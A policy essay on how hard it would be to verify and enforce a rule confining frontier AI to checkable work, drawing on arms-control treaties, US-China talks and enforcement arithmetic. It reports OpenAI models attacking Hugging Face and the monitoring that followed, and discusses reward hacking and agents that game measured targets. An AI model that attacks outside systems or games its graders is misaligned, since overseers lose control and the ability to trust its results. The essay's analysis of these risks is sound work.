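In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are much harder for states to limit than others. The difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more to catch a violation when the uses look alike, and what they see exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

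The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It avoided two verification problems because the missiles had no civilian use and inspectors could count them.

AI has both problems. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish military from civilian uses, not checkable from uncheckable ones, but their reasoning still applies. Inspectors must read a request to know whether the restriction allows it, and the requests come from ministries, banks and hospitals. Limits on training are more promising because inspectors can estimate how much computing a developer has used without reading anyone's work.

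The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that states can agree to restrict a technology according to its purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Inspectors visit declared plants, take samples and compare stocks with records. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But international investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine, a common disinfectant for drinking water, on Syrian towns after the country joined in 2013.

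In that case, investigators had residues and victims to examine. A negotiating memo leaves no such evidence, and its length doesn't reveal its purpose as the size of a chemical stockpile can. The convention also lets a country remove sensitive papers and log off computers to protect its secrets during a surprise inspection, but under the restriction, those papers and computers would be the evidence.

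The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose-based ban but began with no inspections. It permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective reasons, which can look much like work on weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Members later negotiated a draft inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put government and company secrets at risk. A government could raise both objections to inspections of AI use.

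An agreement can do some good even if a few states defy it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues note that it is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea, a former member, built them too. A treaty confining frontier AI to verifiable work could probably tolerate some cheating as well, since using AI to write one memo in secret is much less dangerous than secretly building a superintelligence. But the treaty would collapse if each side came to assume that the other was constantly cheating.

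### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not announced anything that would let either country inspect the other. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks by November, and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still calls it artificial intelligence in its report *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

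On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Sharing testing methods would help both countries find dangerous models, but it would not show either country how the other was using its models.

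Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In his account of the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The US-China agreement on military AI is the closest the two countries have come to confining frontier AI to verifiable work, because it limits what AI may do rather than how capable it may be. It is much weaker, though, because it leaves generals free to take AI's advice and even to approve a plan they don't understand, as do the nuclear powers' promises of human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.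 Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an order to attack looks the same from outside whether a person or an AI decided on it.

Competition over chips makes inspection even harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Such controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they have. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors at TSMC couldn't count. So there is little basis so far for Amodei's hope that democracies will coordinate with authoritarian governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

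### Whether fear could hold a deal together

States sometimes keep a promise because they fear what will happen if everyone breaks it. In the earlier example of two states, each got 0 if both gave up AI advice and −2 if both used it, while a state that used it alone got 8. Suppose they face this choice every year, and that a state that catches the other cheating goes back to using AI for good. Let G be what a cheat gains each year before anyone notices, D what each side loses each year once both use AI, and δ the value of next year relative to this one. Honesty pays if the yearly chance of being caught, q, satisfies

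$$q > \frac{(1-\delta)\,G}{\delta\,D}$$

With G at 8, D at 2 and δ at 0.9, q has to be above 44%. No known method of inspecting use comes close to that for a ministry with its own servers. But the more both states fear unchecked AI, the lower q can be. If they feared it enough to put D at 20, q would only have to be above 4.4%, and a spy or a whistleblower might be enough to reach that.

Both states have to be afraid of AI, however. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he worries more about losing America's lead than about what AI might do. A government could also believe that AI is dangerous only in its rival's hands. Its fear would then be a reason to cheat.

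*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that if a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centres themselves. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and holds that the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and build large data centres far from cities. This kind of deterrence needs no inspectors, because each state acts on what its own intelligence services find.

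Intelligence about a rival's AI projects could easily be wrong, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A state that thought its rival was about to succeed would also be tempted to strike early. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

The threat is even less convincing as a way to enforce the restriction. Suppose an attack had a 1% chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 5,000 on the scale used above. Its expected loss would be 50, five times the 10 that a state loses in a year when only its rival uses AI advice. The rival could work this out too, so it would not expect an attack over a trade memo. Sabotage wouldn't necessarily stop the advice either, because the ministry could run another copy of the model somewhere else. It would also interrupt all the permitted work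 in the same data centre.

Sabotage is a more believable response to AI research run by AI on an enormous cluster than to other forbidden work. This research probably needs the most computing, so rivals have the best chance of noticing it, and it could change the balance of power enough for them to risk a cyberattack. A treaty that banned only this research would be easier to verify and enforce than one that covered all the forbidden work, though it would still let ministers ask AI what to concede in negotiations.

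## What would wear the restriction down

A developer or a state keeps a rule when breaking it doesn't pay. Let G be what it would gain by breaking the restriction, p the chance that someone catches it, P the penalty, and C the value of the cooperation it would lose. Obeying is at least as good as cheating if

$$G \le pP + C$$

If a developer has a turnover of 100, and 40 of that is pure profit from forbidden work, a fine of 3% of turnover, as under the EU's AI Act, would cost it 3. It would gain 37 by cheating even if regulators were certain to catch it. If they had a 50% chance of catching it and no cooperation was at stake, the penalty would have to reach 80 to deter it, which is more than the 60 the developer would earn in a year by obeying.

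If cooperation were worth 20 to the developer, a penalty of 40 would be enough. That value would have to come from the danger the rule averts, because every developer would earn more if the rule collapsed. It therefore depends on how much developers fear that danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. That suggests OpenAI puts some value on cooperation, but it doesn't show that the company would give up 40% of its revenue for it.

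The gain from cheating also grows as models improve. Suppose permitted revenue stays at 60 while the value of forbidden work doubles every year:

| | Forbidden revenue | Turnover | Penalty needed if p is 50% | Penalty as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| After 1 year | 80 | 140 | 160 | 114% |
| After 2 years | 160 | 220 | 320 | 145% |

A fine set at 80% of turnover would be too small within a year unless permitted work grew as fast as forbidden work. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. If agents' new abilities are mostly in longer and riskier jobs, forbidden work will probably grow faster.

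### Profit for one firm, harm for others

Unchecked AI may be profitable even for a firm that judges its risks correctly, because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a lender saves £1m a year by letting AI set its lending policy, and nobody can check the policy in time. Each year there is a 1% chance of a failure that costs £500m. The lender's owners can't lose more than the £50m their firm is worth, so their expected loss is £500,000 a year and they gain £500,000 overall. The expected loss to everyone, including the owners, is £5m a year, which is £4m more than the lender saves.

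Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy. They describe a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which AI agents produce work that meets every measured target but misses what people wanted, while the harm builds up unseen. The restriction would then be hard to defend inside a company, because managers who obeyed it would see rivals producing more and would have no figure for the harm they were avoiding. The argument comes from a theoretical model, so it gives a reason firms would want to cheat but no estimate of how many would.

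Under the same model, the loose version could reduce the supply of experts it depends on. Experienced lawyers learned to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones. If AI writes the drafts, fewer juniors will get that practice, and in ten years fewer people will be able to check the work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to replace work rather than assist it. The strict version would largely avoid this problem in law, where juniors would still write the drafts, but not in programming.

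### Staff who use it anyway

A company can officially follow the restriction while its employees break it. Catalini and colleagues cite the researcher Ethan Mollick's term "secret cyborgs" for people who use AI to produce more and hide it from their managers. Performance measures rarely record careful checking, so an employee who skips it looks more productive.

Fining the company does little about this, because employees weigh their own gains and risks. Suppose an analyst saves 200 hours a year by asking a chatbot for forbidden advice, and values that time at £30 an hour, or £6,000 in total. If the analyst has a 1% chance of being caught and losing a job worth £50,000, the expected penalty is only £500. The employer would have to catch at least 12% of such analysts each year to make obeying the rule worthwhile. The conference reviewers faced a similar choice, and hundreds of them broke a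 ban they had personally agreed to.

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT across the country over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for the first two business days of the block, then recovered. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change.

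The recovery might mean people had got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 percentage points on the first working day, on a scale that adjusts for total searches. They averaged about 21 points above normal for the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that developers lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT.

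That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The search and Tor figures cover everyone in Italy, so they can't show that the programmers who recovered were the people who bought VPNs. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that some may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available. The size of the fall in releases is also uncertain, because releases are rare and the paper's standard error allows for a drop of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Its broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. It leaves out later weeks because people with workarounds would have made the effect harder to measure.

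Italy's ban blocked ChatGPT entirely, which is technically simpler than blocking one kind of use across every AI product. People needed a VPN to get around the ban, whereas someone who wants strategic advice from a restricted model may only need to reword the question. But the order was directed at OpenAI, so users had little to fear. A bank that could lose its licence over a breach would watch its staff much more closely. The restriction would probably hold best in large regulated firms, less well in small ones, and worst among people working alone.

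### Exceptions in a crisis

A crisis suddenly raises the gain from cheating, while the penalty and the lost cooperation still lie in the future. In an ordinary week, a foreign ministry may not think AI advice on a trade deal is worth breaking a treaty. If a rival gives it two days to answer an ultimatum, the same ministry may believe that AI advice could help it prevent a war, and almost no penalty could outweigh that. The government may not have to hide the violation, since it can grant itself an exception.

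No government has been through a crisis under the restriction, so the case for this pressure rests mostly on incentives. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some indirect evidence. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act over two narrow limits on military use, and a government at war would have a stronger reason to use it against a much broader rule.

Exceptions are also hard to withdraw. If officials consult AI and war doesn't break out, they may credit the advice, even though nobody knows what would have happened without it. They will then find it easier to ask for the next exception.

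A government could limit the damage from exceptions by approving one question at a time and making each approval expire within days. OpenAI used a similar case-by-case process this summer. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it paused frontier models in its research clusters on any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before deciding whether it could resume. But OpenAI was reviewing its own research, which could wait, while a ministry in a crisis would be judging its own urgent request.

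### Pledges that developers and governments loosened

Google's old promise on weapons is the closest precedent, because it limited what people could use AI for. Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, along with surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, as Data Center Dynamics reports. Google removed these promises on 4 February 2025, after less than seven years. Fortune (2025) reports that two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, described a "global competition" for leadership in AI. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to a second Fortune (2025) article. The promises covered far less of Google's business than the restriction would.

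OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, says that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark. The clause permits OpenAI to loosen its rules but didn't loosen any when it was published, and the duty to announce a change is stricter than anything Google had promised.

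Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this firmer commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

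Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited slow government action, later protections that might be impossible for one company to provide, and capability thresholds that had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could not show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that it was high. By the time laboratory trials finished, stronger models were out. The loose version of the restriction would have the same problem, since people would have to keep deciding whether a check was good enough for the latest model.

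The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes a situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses, others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped its commitment because of what rivals might do, before any of them had put it in that position. An agreement on the restriction could fail in the same way even if nobody cheated.

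The EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI looks similar but is a weaker example. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules were delayed because companies needed technical standards and guidelines that weren't ready. The same law also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Legislators delayed broad duties whose details were unsettled, but tightened the law where the harm was obvious and had clear victims. The restriction more closely resembles the delayed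 duties.

A developer could try to make its pledge sturdier by tying it to what others do, so that the pledge doesn't require it to sacrifice itself for nothing. Anthropic's policy contains three such promises. If the company has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions. And if a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

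A conditional pledge can collapse once a single participant loses the others' trust. Suppose six developers each obey the restriction as long as they have good evidence that the other five do. If each has an independent 10% chance per year of giving the others reason for doubt, the agreement has a 53% chance of lasting one year and a 15% chance of lasting three. Because it is so hard to inspect how developers use their AI, honest ones could easily come under suspicion.

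### Lawsuits, insurance and accidents

If the law required the lender in the earlier example to insure against the full £500m of harm it risked, a fair premium would be at least £5m a year. That is five times what the lender saves by using AI, so it would stop using it even if no inspector visited. Catalini and colleagues want governments to make such insurance possible by requiring standard incident reports and records of what AI agents did. An insurer that refused to cover uncheckable work would in effect be enforcing the restriction, with its own money at stake.

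This works best where the harm is easy to see and trace. In lending, for example, borrowers default within a few years, and a court can compare the loans with the policy. But a company that loses money on an acquisition would have to prove that the advice was bad and that better advice would have avoided the loss. The work was forbidden because there was no way to check this. Insurers would also have few past claims on which to base their prices.

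Accidents have changed developers' behaviour faster than the law has. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. This followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The company also expanded its automatic monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

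After the hack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A visible accident can therefore make a developer value cooperation more and raise the chance of a real penalty.

But the reforms deal with the kind of accident that happened. OpenAI isolated its models from the internet and watched them more closely, but it didn't stop people from asking them for strategic advice. Bad advice rarely causes an event that anyone could report as an AI accident. The attack also relied on the kind of technical skill that developers could still train under the restriction, so the public might reasonably ask for stronger containment instead.

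Public criticism seems to be a weaker force. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Anthropic didn't restore its old promise. In April it added a statement that it might pause even in cases the policy didn't cover, and called that revision mostly a clarification. Critics can embarrass a company that breaks its word, but they will have less effect if people stop believing pledges in the first place.

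### New checks, real and nominal

Better ways to check AI work are the most promising way to keep the rule in place, because they reduce the gain from cheating, G. If engineers find a reliable test for a quarter of the forbidden work, that work becomes permitted and G falls from 40 to 30. The penalty needed to deter cheating, at a 50% chance of detection, then falls from 80 to 60.

Anyone who wants to get round the restriction can take the same route. A company can write a rubric for negotiating memos, have a model mark the memos against it, and declare that the work now has a check. This is safer than cheating because an inspector could not catch the company breaking a rule. Every firm in the field also has an incentive to accept the new label, since they all get their customers back.

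Training a model to score well on a weak rubric makes the rubric a worse measure of quality. OpenAI lists reward hacking among the behaviours that create growing risk as models improve, and defines it as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. It is working to stop models from exploiting weaknesses in their graders. If a company trains its system to do well on the memo rubric, marks will rise, but perhaps only because the system has learned what the grader rewards.

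Regulators could tell a real advance from a relabelled task by asking three things:

1. **What has changed in the world?** A real advance comes with something new, such as a faster laboratory test, a better record of outcomes or a mathematical definition that nobody had written before. If the only new thing is a scoring sheet, the task is probably as hard to check as it was.
2. **Does the check catch planted faults?** A separate team should write outputs that are badly wrong but designed to pass.
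3. **Do results improve along with scores?** If a system's marks rise from 60 to 90 while its users do no better, the score has stopped measuring their success.

Suppose a team tests the memo rubric on 50 sensible memos and 50 to which it has added a ruinous concession. The rubric passes 45 of the sensible memos and 42 of the ruinous ones. Of the 87 memos that pass, 48% are ruinous, compared with 50% of the original 100, so the ministry learns almost nothing from a pass. A check that passed the same 45 sensible memos but only one ruinous one would cut the share to about 2%.

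Here is how the three questions might sort some proposed moves:

| Proposed move | What is new | Likely result of planting faults | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems in a field that Lean couldn't previously express | Definitions that mathematicians have written and reviewed | The checker rejects false proofs | Real |
| Protein designs, after a laboratory test falls from a year to a week | A faster test | The test rejects proteins that don't attach | Real for attachment, but not for safety in patients |
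| Negotiating memos with a rubric | A scoring sheet | Ruinous memos pass | Relabelling |
| Negotiating memos that a second AI approves | Another opinion | Faults that both systems overlook get through | Relabelling, unless the second AI catches what the first was told to hide |

Someone other than the seller has to run these tests and repeat them as models improve, because a check that caught one model's mistakes may miss a stronger model's. Anthropic's slow laboratory trials suggest that results could arrive after the tested model is out of date. It would be safer to keep the work forbidden until a new check has passed, though the firms waiting for a decision would press regulators to hurry.

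Real progress in checking also has to keep up with progress in AI. If better models double the value of forbidden work each year and new checks allow a quarter of it to be permitted, the gain from cheating still rises from 40 to 60 in the first year. To hold it at 40, researchers would have to find good checks for half of the forbidden work every year.
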